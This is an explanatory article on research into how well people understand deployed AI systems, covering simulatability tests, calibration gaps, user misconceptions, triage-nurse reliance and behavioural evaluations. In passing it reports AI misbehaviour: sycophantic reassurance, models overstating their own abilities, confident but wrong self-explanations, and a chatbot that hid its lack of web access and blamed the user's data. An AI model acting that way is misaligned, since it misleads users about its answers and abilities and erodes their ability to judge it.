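# Research on making deployed AI systems understandable to the people who rely on them

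## What it means to understand an AI system one relies on

Research on making AI systems understandable examines what these systems do, how they do it, and how well the people who rely on them understand both. It draws on computer science, psychology and human factors (the study of how people work with machines). This research has become more important as more people use AI. At the start of 2026, almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI systems, which can handle many kinds of task, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Most of these people cannot predict how a system will answer, and the companies that built it can only partly explain its answers. The understanding gap is what the people relying on a system don't know about what it does and why.

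### How a model comes to do what it does

A language model takes in text and produces a likely continuation. It does this with an artificial neural network, which is a long chain of simple mathematical operations. The program turns words into lists of numbers, the network passes these through many layers, and the last layer gives a probability for each word that could come next. Numbers called parameters set the strength of the connections inside the network. A large model has billions or trillions of them, and they stay the same from one question to the next. The network also computes numbers called activations as it processes each input, so these change with every prompt.

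Nobody knows how to choose good parameters in advance. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) explains that developers start with random values and train the network only to predict the next word after a snippet of text. Suppose the snippet is "The nurse took the patient's" and the next word is "pulse". The untrained network assigns "pulse" no higher a probability than thousands of other words. A separate algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make "pulse" slightly more likely, and the process repeats with another snippet. Mathematically, training lowers the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network assigned to the actual next word. After trillions of repetitions, the network handles grammar and many facts, because both help it predict the next word.

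This stage, pre-training, produces a base model. In post-training, developers refine it with examples of good answers and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program verifies as correct, such as the solution to a maths problem. Many recent models also learn to write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer.

Developers choose an AI system's training data, network layout, training task and rewards, but not its parameter values or the procedures those values carry out. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." In ordinary software, a rule that sounds an alarm when a heart rate passes 120 is written in the code, where another programmer can find it. A language model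 may well behave as if it had such a rule, but no line of code states it. Developers can read every parameter and record every activation, which is more than any neuroscientist can do with a brain, and still be unable to explain the model's behavior. Martin Wattenberg, a language model researcher at Harvard, told Quanta Magazine that the work resembles growing tomatoes, because one can water and weed a plant without knowing how it works.

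Part of the gap in understanding exists because companies don't disclose what they know, not because research has yet to find the answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop, safeguard and evaluate most of the advanced models, partly because companies protect trade secrets.

People also usually use a deployed system rather than a bare model. The system includes the model and the instructions, tools, filters and interface around it. In the report's example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access. A shop's customer-service bot may run on another company's model with the shop's own instructions. Testing the model alone can therefore miss what the system does. Developers also keep updating these systems after release, so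 a user's mental model (a working idea of what the system can do, how it does it and when it fails) can go out of date without warning.

### Predicting, explaining and relying

Understanding an AI system can mean being able to predict what it will do, knowing why it did something, or knowing when to rely on it. A person can easily have one of these abilities without the others.

*Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* (Jiang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI assistant in nine emergency departments in Shanghai. The assistant, a narrower tool than a chatbot, takes a patient's vital signs from the hospital's records, analyses the stated complaint, and recommends an urgency level from I to IV. The nurse can accept, question or override the recommendation and remains responsible for the decision.

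Suppose a nurse has worked with an AI triage assistant for a year. She can usually predict its recommendation, such as Level II for an older patient with chest pain and a fast pulse. She may still not know whether the age, the word "chest" or the pulse decided it. If the screen correctly shows that it was the pulse, she knows the reason, but that alone isn't enough for her to judge whether to accept the next recommendation. She also needs knowledge from her own training, for instance that beta blockers slow the heart, so a very sick patient who takes them can have a reassuring pulse. Her colleague has noticed that the assistant tends to rank patients too low when they speak through an interpreter, so he checks those cases himself. He knows when to rely on it, in this respect at least, although he can't explain the fault.

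Overreliance means accepting a wrong output, and underreliance means rejecting a correct one. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, measured both in an online pilot study of 68 clinicians, 59 of them nurses. Each clinician saw 21 fictional cases with AI recommendations, 11 of them wrong, and learned after each case whether the recommendation had been correct. The clinicians accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and rejected about 16% of the correct ones (112 of 680). They did trust the wrong recommendations less than the correct ones, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale.

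The 50% figure can't be assumed to hold in a hospital ward, because the patients were fictional and a hospital would probably not buy an assistant that is wrong more than half the time. The more interesting result is that a clinician's doubts about a recommendation often did not change the decision.

People's reports that they understand a system are weak evidence that they do. Jiang and colleagues surveyed 162 triage nurses and found that those who thought the assistant gave clear reasons also viewed it more favourably. The survey did not test whether the nurses could predict the assistant's recommendations or catch its errors. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 45 of 57 acute-care clinicians agreed that understanding an AI's outputs increases their trust, and the same number had concerns about overreliance. If an explanation raises trust in both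 good and bad advice, it will increase the overreliance that concerns these clinicians.

### Who needs to know what

How much understanding is enough depends on who needs it. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) lists seven objectives that lead people to ask for explanations of a machine-learning system, including debugging it, checking that it complies with a standard, deciding what to do with an output, justifying an action to someone else, and contesting a decision. At the triage desk, such needs divide roughly as follows.

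| Who | What they mainly need to know | With a triage assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | What in the model or its training causes an error, and what would remove it | Why it ranks some heart patients too low, and whether a repair would upset other cases |
| Outside auditor | Whether the system meets a legal, ethical or safety standard | Whether it misjudges some groups of patients more often than others |
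| Deploying organisation | How the system performs in its own setting, and who answers for mistakes | Whether it works with this hospital's patients, and what staff should do when they disagree with it |
| Everyday user | How much weight to give the output at hand | Whether Level III is right for the person at the desk |

Suresh and colleagues themselves distrust fixed roles like these. A doctor and a patient may both count as "consumers" of a model although they need very different explanations, and one person's needs change with experience. Debugging isn't only for engineers either, since the people who live with a system's errors are often better placed to notice them. The table also omits the patient, who never uses the assistant but waits longer if it is wrong and may want to contest the result.

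The roles still help answer one question, which is who ends up using a research finding. Suresh and colleagues observed that many explanation methods have no specified user, and so are most understandable to the people who build the models. Organisations told interviewers that they wanted to give users insight, but only their own developers were using the methods. That was in 2021, before ChatGPT, but it is a reason to ask who can use the results of any newer method.

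### Simulatability: a test of prediction

People's own reports of understanding are weak evidence that they understand a system, so researchers often test whether they can predict its output on an input for which they haven't seen the output. The accuracy of these predictions is called simulatability. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) distinguishes two versions, following earlier work by Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal. In forward simulation, the person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, its output and an explanation, then predicts the output for an altered version of the input.

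Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran the counterfactual version with 28 volunteers. Participants read a yes-or-no question and the answer of a "robot", which was really the older model GPT-4. They then predicted its answer to a follow-up question, which might change "all" to "some" or replace a key word. The instructions told them to predict the robot's answer even where they thought it wrong. In one phase they saw only the robot's first answer. In the other they also saw its explanation. The measure of interest is the difference:

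gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Participants' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, on questions where random guessing would score 50%. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, and most felt they understood the robot better. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people anticipate the model. That seems generous for a gain of about fifteen answers in 700 from a small group, though they do call the improvement modest and uneven. In some cases, a persuasive detail in the explanation led a participant to drop a correct prediction.

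Human studies are slow, so researchers increasingly use a second AI model in place of the person. This changes what the test measures, because a strong model may predict the answer from what it already knows, without using the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* names this problem in its subtitle. In Hong and Roth's study, the AI judge agreed with the human participants' yes-or-no predictions only about 60% of the time, so it was a poor substitute for them. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested five AI simulators of differing strength on explanations of unusual model behaviour. Explanations from models without special training did not improve the simulators' predictions. After researchers trained models to explain themselves, the explanations helped the weak simulators but misled the strong ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong.

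Even a well-run test with human participants measures only whether people can predict a system's output. A nurse who correctly predicts every time that the assistant will say "Level III" still has to know whether Level III is correct, and if she could always tell, she would not need the assistant. Specific outputs are also hard to predict when a system outperforms its users. *AI Behavioral Science* (Jackson, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2016 game against the champion Lee Sedol in which the Go program AlphaGo played a move that went against centuries of conventional wisdom, and the program won. Hardly any spectator could have predicted that move, though many could by then have predicted that the program would play well. For very capable systems, the predictions worth testing are probably coarser, such as whether the answer will be correct, whether the system will refuse, or whether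 it will invent a source.

### The argument that the window is narrowing

In June 2026, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West of the Swiss university EPFL argued in a *Science* editorial, *A narrowing window to understand AI*, that the chance to keep AI understandable is shrinking. They base their argument on three trends, which TechRadar summarises in *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*.

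AI systems increasingly design and refine other AI systems, in cycles that people may be unable to follow. People still see the results, but the mechanisms behind them become harder to explain. Horvitz and West call this operational opacity, and they want systems that contribute to their own development to produce explanations and supporting material that people can examine. AI agents, which are systems that act with little supervision, also increasingly communicate with one another, and their exchanges may drift away from human language and ways of reasoning. The result would be interactional opacity, in which behaviour stays coherent among the machines but makes little sense to an observer. The proposed remedy is to study these networks of agents closely and encourage forms of communication that people can follow. A third trend is that agents that stay with a person for a long time build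 up an increasingly detailed picture of that person's preferences, fears and need to belong, while the person's understanding of the system gets worse.

Horvitz and West consider partial understanding useful if it exposes a risk early enough to act on, and they do not ask anyone to understand every parameter. *When the Creation Becomes Opaque* (2026), a philosophical commentary on their editorial, similarly argues that a system can count as intelligible if people can investigate and challenge it at the level that matters for its use. Horvitz and West fear dependence on systems "that we can neither adequately understand nor effectively guide", and also that people will gradually lose interest in trying.

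The argument is hard to check because the window narrows only if the systems change faster than knowledge of how they work accumulates. That knowledge has grown. Wattenberg told Quanta Magazine in 2025 that his field was "well ahead of where we were five years ago". The three trends make it plausible that the systems are changing faster still, but they do not measure the difference in speed.

Barez and colleagues describe a narrower problem, the "interpretability gap" between what models do and what "we" understand about the internal mechanisms by which they do it. This gap concerns the model more than the system around it, and why the model behaves as it does more than when to rely on it. In practice "we" means researchers, who worry that a model might conceal other aims that behavioural tests alone could miss. An auditor has good reason to share that worry. But closing the gap completely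 would not help the nurse unless someone turned the findings into a repair, a warning or a rule she could follow. She could also learn to use the assistant well from accurate error rates for patients like hers, even if its mechanism remained obscure.

Horvitz and West want to join the study of mechanisms with a "psychology" of AI, the systematic study of how these systems behave. Behavioural science can mean two things here. Jackson and colleagues separate research on the behaviour of AI systems from research on how people and AI systems affect each other. (They also include the use of AI as a tool for studying people, which is a different subject.) To study a system's behaviour, a researcher might offer it many choices about sharing or risking money and work out what goal it acts as if it were pursuing. The system need not really have that goal, as long as the description predicts its next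 choice. To study the people who use a system, the researcher has to observe what those people believe, accept and reject. Tests of a triage assistant alone might find that one in twenty of its recommendations is wrong, but finding out whether nurses catch the errors requires a study of the nurses.

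## How far people's expectations are from what AI systems do

Researchers measure the understanding gap by comparing what people expect of a system with what it does. In some studies, people predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. In others, they see the answer and estimate how likely it is to be right. Researchers also search conversation records for requests that the system had no way to carry out. Most of the figures are for models released between 2022 and 2024, so they are better evidence of how people form expectations than of how well today's systems perform.

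### Guessing one answer from another

Nobody can test a general-purpose model on every question before relying on it, so people try a few questions and generalise. Someone who sees a model solve a college physics problem will probably trust it with elementary maths, but won't conclude anything about its knowledge of Japanese literature. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) calls this step the human generalisation function and measures it with a large survey.

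Each participant read a question and estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer it correctly. The participant then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. If b(x) is the first estimate for question x, and b(x | x′) is the estimate after seeing the answer to question x′, then

change in belief = b(x | x′) − b(x)

The questions came from two standard benchmarks, MMLU (exam-style questions in 57 subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (here, 22 tasks chosen to be difficult for language models). In a pilot with random pairs of questions, most people didn't change their estimates. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small, older language model, to find pairs likely to change people's estimates, and showed participants more of those. They collected 18,972 examples.

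People generalised in fairly consistent ways. Given one new pair that had changed people's beliefs and one that had not, BERT could tell which was which about 81% of the time. A simple rule based only on whether the model being judged had answered the other question correctly was right 60% of the time. Wrong answers also affected beliefs more than right ones. BERT's predicted chance of a change in belief averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. For example, BERT predicted that a correct answer to an easy question about colour would do little for people's trust in the model's chemistry, but that a wrong answer would damage it.

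*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), which reports a laboratory experiment, cites work by Dreyfuss and Raux showing that people judge language models by human ideas of difficulty, which would be sensible for a student but don't apply to the models. Vafa and colleagues give examples from Llama-2 70B, an open model from 2023. It calculated an economic quantity correctly but failed at basic arithmetic. It also kept track of who was playing which position in a football match, then failed a problem with almost the same wording. In each case, seeing the correct answer made people more confident that the model would answer the other question correctly, but it got that question wrong.

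### Can a better model serve people worse?

An ordinary benchmark measures accuracy on a fixed set of questions. In practice people choose the questions, and their choice depends on what they think the model can do. Vafa and colleagues write the accuracy of a model f in use as

accuracy in use = Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x))

Here t is 1 if the model answers question x correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and h(x | f) is the share of people's questions to the model that are x. Because h depends on the model, a model can correctly answer every question another model can, plus others, and still have lower accuracy in use.

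In one example, one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who correctly sees that the first model is good only for arithmetic uses it only for that, and its accuracy is 100%. If the same user decides that the second model can do all mathematics and gives it equal numbers of the three kinds of problem, its accuracy is 67%. The second model does give the user correct calculus answers that the first could not, so whether it is worse depends on how much harm its wrong answers do.

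The researchers included that cost in a score for how well people's beliefs fit a model:

score = y · b + α · (1 − y) · (1 − b)

The model's answer is either right (y = 1) or wrong (y = 0), b is how likely the person thinks it is to be right, and α is the weight on wrong answers. A weight of 1 corresponds to someone who uses the model whenever success seems more likely than not, and a weight of 99 to someone who wants to be 99% sure of success before using it. The final scores run from 0 to 1.

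Of the eight models tested, GPT-4 had the best score at the 50% threshold, 0.569, and the small model Alpaca had the worst, 0.466. At the 99% threshold, Alpaca had the best score, 0.392, and GPT-4 had the worst, 0.379. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, which makes them a worse choice where mistakes have serious consequences.

That conclusion rests on a difference of 0.013. At a weight of 99, correct answers hardly count, so the score is close to people's average doubt about the questions the model gets wrong. A score of 0.38 or 0.39 means that people gave these questions a little over a 60% chance of success, and the figure for GPT-4 was only one or two percentage points higher than for Alpaca. GPT-4 also gets no credit in this score for failing fewer questions. The beliefs in this part of the study were BERT's estimates for 500 sampled pairs,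 not new judgements from people. The evidence that people trust models too much on questions the models will fail is much stronger than the evidence that this problem is worst for the best models.

The framework also assumes that people decide where to use AI based on their beliefs about it. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) compared the share of people who said they would use AI for a task with the share who did. Almost nobody said they would use it to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% did. More than 21% used it to work out what day comes two days after Monday. People who use AI this casually probably aren't weighing its chance of success each time.

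### How beliefs carry over between tasks

Nobody seems to have repeated Vafa and colleagues' survey with current models. The closest later experiment used a scripted "AI", which avoids the problem of ageing models. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with what appeared to be one system on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about pictures. Its accuracy was fixed for each task. Over 30 trials, each person decided whether to accept its output or act independently.

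Participants carried their beliefs from one task to the next. Those whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Within a task they learned from experience, but they changed their beliefs only about half as much as Bayes' rule prescribes. For example, suppose a person starts at 50% and holds that belief as strongly as if they had seen five successes and five failures. After the AI gives five correct answers in a row, the Bayesian estimate is 10/15, or 67%, but someone who updates half as much gets to about 58%.

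Biswas and colleagues expected a rational user to form new expectations of an AI system for each task. That seems too strict, because a system that is good at one task may well be good at another. It is a more serious problem when people keep assuming this despite evidence against it. According to *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expected an AI agent's abilities to be highly correlated even after they had seen otherwise, and they never fully learned its particular strengths and weaknesses.

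### The calibration gap

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can judge whether a model's answer is right after reading it. They compared these judgments with the model's internal confidence, which users don't normally see. For a multiple-choice question, this confidence is the probability the model assigns to its chosen letter relative to the other letters. For a short answer, the researchers asked the model whether its own answer was true or false and used the probability it gave to "true".

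In the two main experiments, 301 participants in the United States each judged 40 answers. For each one, they read the question and the model's explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The calibration gap is the difference between how well the model's internal confidence matches its accuracy and how well the readers' confidence matches that accuracy.

Suppose a model is 60% confident in each of 100 answers and gets 60 of them right, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated on these questions. If readers of the same answers are 85% confident in them on average, their confidence is 25 points too high, and the calibration gap is 25 points.

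Real confidence levels vary, so the researchers sorted the answers into bins of similar confidence and averaged the errors. The result is the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) · |conf_m − acc_m|

In this formula, n_m is the number of answers in bin m, N is the total number of answers, conf_m is the average confidence in the bin and acc_m is the share of its answers that are correct. In the example, the model's ECE is 0 and the readers' is |0.85 − 0.60| = 0.25. ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so it has to be read together with the direction of the error.

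Good calibration isn't enough, though. A reader who gives every answer a 60% chance would have an ECE of 0 in this example but could not tell a right answer from a wrong one. That ability is called discrimination, and the researchers measured it with the AUC, or area under the curve. Take every possible pair of one correct and one incorrect answer. The AUC is the share of these pairs in which the correct answer received the higher confidence:

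AUC = (number of pairs in which C_correct > C_incorrect) / (N_correct · N_incorrect)

A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The table shows both measures. Its last column comes from an attempt to improve the wording of the explanations.

| Model and questions | Measure | Model's internal confidence | Readers, default explanations | Readers, reworded explanations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
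| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | ECE (lower is better) | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| | AUC (higher is better) | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | ECE | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| | AUC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | ECE | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| | AUC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

Readers given the models' default explanations did only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal confidence separated the two much better, but the explanations left out most of that information. People who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a topic were not reliably better at judging the answers.

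The calibration results are less uniform. Readers were clearly overconfident on the multiple-choice questions, but on trivia their calibration was almost as good as the model's. The amount of overconfidence in this study is also not a good estimate for everyday use, because the researchers included unusually many questions on which the models were unsure, so that every level of confidence would appear about equally often. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a large sample of trivia questions right, but only 63% of those in the experiment. A reader who expected 85% would have been correct about trivia in general and still looked 22 points overconfident. The poor discrimination is harder to attribute to the choice of questions, because it doesn't depend on readers knowing the overall accuracy.

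### What longer answers and expressions of doubt do

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", each in three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The third kind gave only the answer and the expression of confidence, in about nine words.

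Readers were more confident in longer explanations, but these didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones (their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement). As one would hope, their confidence rose with the certainty expressed, from "I am not sure" to "I am somewhat sure" to "I am sure".

The researchers then matched the wording to the model's internal confidence. For GPT-3.5, they used "not sure" for answers with confidence up to 65%, "somewhat sure" from 65% to 75%, and "sure" above that. This narrowed the gap for all three models. With GPT-3.5, the readers' ECE fell from 0.264 to 0.150, and their AUC rose from 0.589 to 0.694.

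No participant used a system that worked this way. The researchers took the ratings from the second experiment and kept those for which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. They also picked the cut-offs that gave the best results on these same ratings, which inflates the results. Averaged over all possible cut-offs, the ECE for the GPT-3.5 readers was 0.203 and the AUC was 0.649. Both are still better than with the default explanations, but the gain in AUC is only a little over half as large as with the best cut-offs.

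Rewording the explanations helped participants judge the model better but did not make their own answers more accurate, because they could doubt an answer without knowing the correct one. On the multiple-choice questions, participants gave their own answers after reading the model's and agreed with it 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Outside an experiment, a person with doubts could look the answer up or ask someone, so the rewording might be more useful than these results suggest.

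It isn't clear why the models wrote with more confidence than their internal probabilities justified. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences encourages long and convincing explanations because people prefer them. Another possibility is that once a model has written an answer, the most likely continuation is text that supports it. The researchers tested neither idea.

### Wrong ideas about what a system can do

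People can also be wrong about what a system can do at all. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, looked for such mistakes in WildChat, a public collection of about a million chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. The chatbot, which ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, could not access the web, run code, receive files or remember earlier conversations, so the researchers could be certain that some requests were impossible.

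Researchers used AI models to screen 11,429 English conversations containing Python code, then checked the remaining 754 by hand. In 450 of them, the user appeared to hold at least one of eight misconceptions. The most common, in 221 conversations, was that the assistant could open a web page or another online resource. In 84, the user asked it to run a program, and in 62, to produce a picture, a plot or other non-text output. Fewer users expected it to remember an earlier chat or access their computer.

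Another 85 users treated the assistant as a calculator, for instance by asking it for the value of an integral. This is weaker evidence of a mistaken expectation, because these users may have expected the answer to be right only most of the time. O'Brien and colleagues note that chat records can't prove what anyone believed, since some people may have been testing the assistant's limits.

The 450 conversations are about 4% of those screened. The true share may be higher, since the screening could miss cases. The researchers had also flagged 10% of an earlier random sample (50 of 500 conversations), using a longer list of misconceptions. At either rate, most conversations contained no visible mistake of this kind.

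The assistant's responses to impossible requests are perhaps more worrying. It explicitly said that it lacked some ability in only about a quarter of the conversations about web access. In one conversation, a user linked to a weather dataset and asked for a program to analyse it. The assistant guessed the column names in its code, and the program failed. When the user reported the error, the assistant told them to make sure that those columns existed in the dataset. A user could easily conclude that the data was at fault. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers show what a tool can do by some means other than the conversation itself.

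Many of these requests would be reasonable today. In 2023, for example, OpenAI introduced an optional tool for paying customers that runs Python, and it later made the tool a default feature. Whether a belief is a misconception depends on the product, the date and sometimes the subscription. Someone who learned in 2023 that chatbots can't run code may now underestimate them.

People also hold more general theories of how these systems work. Lin (2026) argues in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that the popular ones exaggerate something true. People who call a chatbot "just autocomplete", for example, are right about pre-training but leave out the later training and the tools around the model. The other five misconceptions are that models produce only the average of the internet, that they merely memorise, that they remember either everything about a user or nothing, that safety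 training is a removable filter, and that models either think like humans or understand nothing.

The misconception about memory has the most practical consequences for ordinary users. The model's parameters stay fixed, but the text of the current conversation works as a short-term memory, and the company may also store information about the user separately. Lin advises asking where a product stores information and how it reuses it, which users can find out only if the company discloses it. Lin makes a conceptual argument and doesn't estimate how many people hold each belief.

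### What people want from an answer

*Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (Cheng, Sieh and colleagues, 2026) found that people expect more objective information from an AI than from another person when they ask both the same question. This matters for questions such as "am I in the wrong?", which models often answer with excessive reassurance, a tendency known as sycophancy.

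The researchers also asked models to describe what the user probably wanted. For requests for personal advice, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the descriptions. The researchers think this is because models learn from conversations between people, in which a friend often wants comfort, and don't adjust for the different expectations people have of an AI. This is plausible, though training on human preferences could produce the same reassurance. If Cheng and colleagues are right about what people expect, a user may mistake a comforting reply for an impartial judgment.

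*Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations*, by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), used follow-up messages to find out what a first answer had lacked. If someone asks for a travel plan and then writes that it has to be cheaper, the follow-up reveals an expectation about cost. The researchers drew 34,876 such expectations from 12,000 conversations, about three per conversation. They then had six models answer the original requests and scored the answers from 1 to 5 on how well they met the expectations. GPT-4o, which was much larger than the other five models, did best with an average of 2.72.

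GPT-4o was also the judge, but its ratings agreed well with those of human annotators on a sample of 283 expectations. A bigger problem is that the test includes only conversations in which the user made a further request, so it can't measure how often people are satisfied. Some of the "expectations" may also be new wishes, since people often discover what they want by reading a first draft. The low scores show that models are poor at anticipating what users will ask for next, but not that users had a wrong idea of the model.

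### Long-term use and agents

These studies measure different things, as does the wider literature on mental models. Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, reviewed 88 studies of how people think AI systems work. Some studies evaluated a particular system, while others collected people's theories about AI in general. Researchers chose their methods based more on the kind of system and the habits of their field than on a theory of what a mental model is. This makes the results hard to combine. A person might describe how a chatbot works well but predict its errors badly, and would then count as having an accurate mental model in one study but not in another.

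Most of the experiments also cover only a single session. The typical participant in Vafa and colleagues' survey spent 12 minutes on it, and the researchers note that people's generalisations may change as they get to know the models. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites surveys in which about a quarter of US adults and more than half of UK adults reported using AI every day. *Tailored to you* also followed people over several sessions with a language model and found that they felt closer to it and told it more about themselves over time, but it could not establish whether one caused the other. The results bear on Horvitz and West's worry about long-term companions, but they don't show whether people became better at predicting the system. To find that out, researchers would have to ask the same people for predictions over many months and track every update to the product.

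A larger omission is that none of the measures above covers agents. *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) points out that these systems adapt and increasingly act for people across files, applications and the web, where a misconception can have concrete consequences. In the experiments on generalisation and calibration, participants only had to judge whether an answer was right. Someone who gives an agent access to their email needs to know which messages it will send, whether it will ask first and when it will stop.

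Asking an AI agent whether it can do a task is not a reliable way to find out. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) tested how well models predict which tasks they can solve. The models were overconfident, and they remained so as they worked through tasks with several steps. Showing them examples of their own past failures substantially reduced overconfidence in some models, particularly Anthropic's Claude models, but did not eliminate it in any.

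Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its second ability is too low, and higher abilities on the other three scales wouldn't help. Across the 15 models, knowledge depended mostly on model size, while models that reason step by step before answering did better at logic, numbers and, more surprisingly, understanding other minds.

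The researchers trained a separate statistical model to make the predictions for each AI model. Its inputs were the 18 ratings for a question and the chance that a guess would be wrong. They compared it with two predictors that use the text of the question. One is a small Llama model fine-tuned for the purpose, and the other uses numerical summaries of the words. The table gives the AUC on questions held out of training, averaged over the 15 AI models with more weight on the more accurate ones.

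| Held out of training | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned Llama | Word summaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Individual questions | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Whole tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The last row matters most, because a person's next request may not resemble any benchmark.

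## What behavioural tests can and cannot predict

A model's own forecast of what it can do is unreliable, so researchers test the model instead. In a behavioural evaluation, they systematically give a system chosen inputs and study its outputs, without looking inside it. The value of the evaluation to someone who relies on the system depends on how well results from a few thousand tested inputs predict its behaviour on untested ones.

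### From a property to a score

An evaluation starts with a property, such as "gives correct information about voting". Researchers collect inputs meant to represent that property, run the system on them, grade the outputs and draw a conclusion about other inputs. A mistake at any step can make the conclusion wrong.

The name of a test is a poor guide to what it measures. Researchers call the match between the two construct validity. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, checked it for 20 benchmarks by rating each question for 18 kinds of demand. A good test of an ability should have questions at many levels of difficulty and require little beyond that ability. Many of the benchmarks failed to meet one of these requirements. One benchmark, based on civil service exams, is meant to test logical reasoning, but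 its questions also make considerable demands of most other kinds, so a model could fail them for lack of knowledge. Three benchmarks for reasoning about time cover such a narrow range of difficulty that they can hardly separate a good model from a slightly better one.

Questions can also be hard for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested. If a model gets 98% of simple additions right, it will score only about 82% (0.98¹⁰) on a test that gives credit for ten correct additions in a row, even though the additions are no harder. Multiple choice raises scores instead, because random guessing gets about a quarter of four-option questions right.

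Construct validity is an even bigger problem when the property being tested is a danger. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes a test with questions about engineering harmless organisms in unusual ways, which stand in for knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic expects that a model that scores poorly couldn't help much, but it doesn't know what score should cause alarm, and it treats the result as weak evidence.

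The choice of inputs matters because an average score depends on the mix of easy and hard questions. On Zhou and colleagues' set of almost 3,800 questions that mainly required knowledge of natural science, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B got 62% right. Repeating the hardest questions 500 times would push its score below 40% with no change to the model. Some questions may also have appeared in the training data, so a correct answer could come from memory.

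A model can answer the same question differently each time it is run. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.48 on the biology questions, but scored 0.79 when Anthropic counted only the best of 30 attempts at each question. A person who asks once can expect the average score, while an expert who keeps trying could get closer to the higher one if they can recognise the best answer. Jackson and colleagues point out that changes in wording, language or framing can also alter the output considerably.

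Another AI model often grades the open-ended answers in behavioural tests, because human graders are slow and expensive. Anthropic, for example, used its older Claude Opus 4.1 to score how "admirably" Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved. A grader from the same family may well share the blind spots of the model it grades.

An average test score is of limited use for predicting how a model will handle new inputs. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 79.8% on a set of competition maths problems. Readers can't tell from that score alone which problems it will get wrong, or how well it will do on a different set.

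### Testing the model instead of the product

In a test for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, seven chatbots answered practical questions about voting before the American elections of November 2026. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) reports that 14% of the answers in October were wrong or out of date. The rate was one in ten for ChatGPT, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in three for Claude.

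Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, because part of the test used its developer interface. Programmers use this interface to build the model into their own products, and it may not include everything Anthropic adds to its own chatbot. A voter who opens the Claude app therefore uses a different deployed system, even if the model is the same. The nonprofit answered that it got comparable results on the web interface. If so, inactive safeguards explain little of Claude's error rate, but a researcher who had used only the developer interface could not have known that. Such figures also go out of date quickly. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers about elections.

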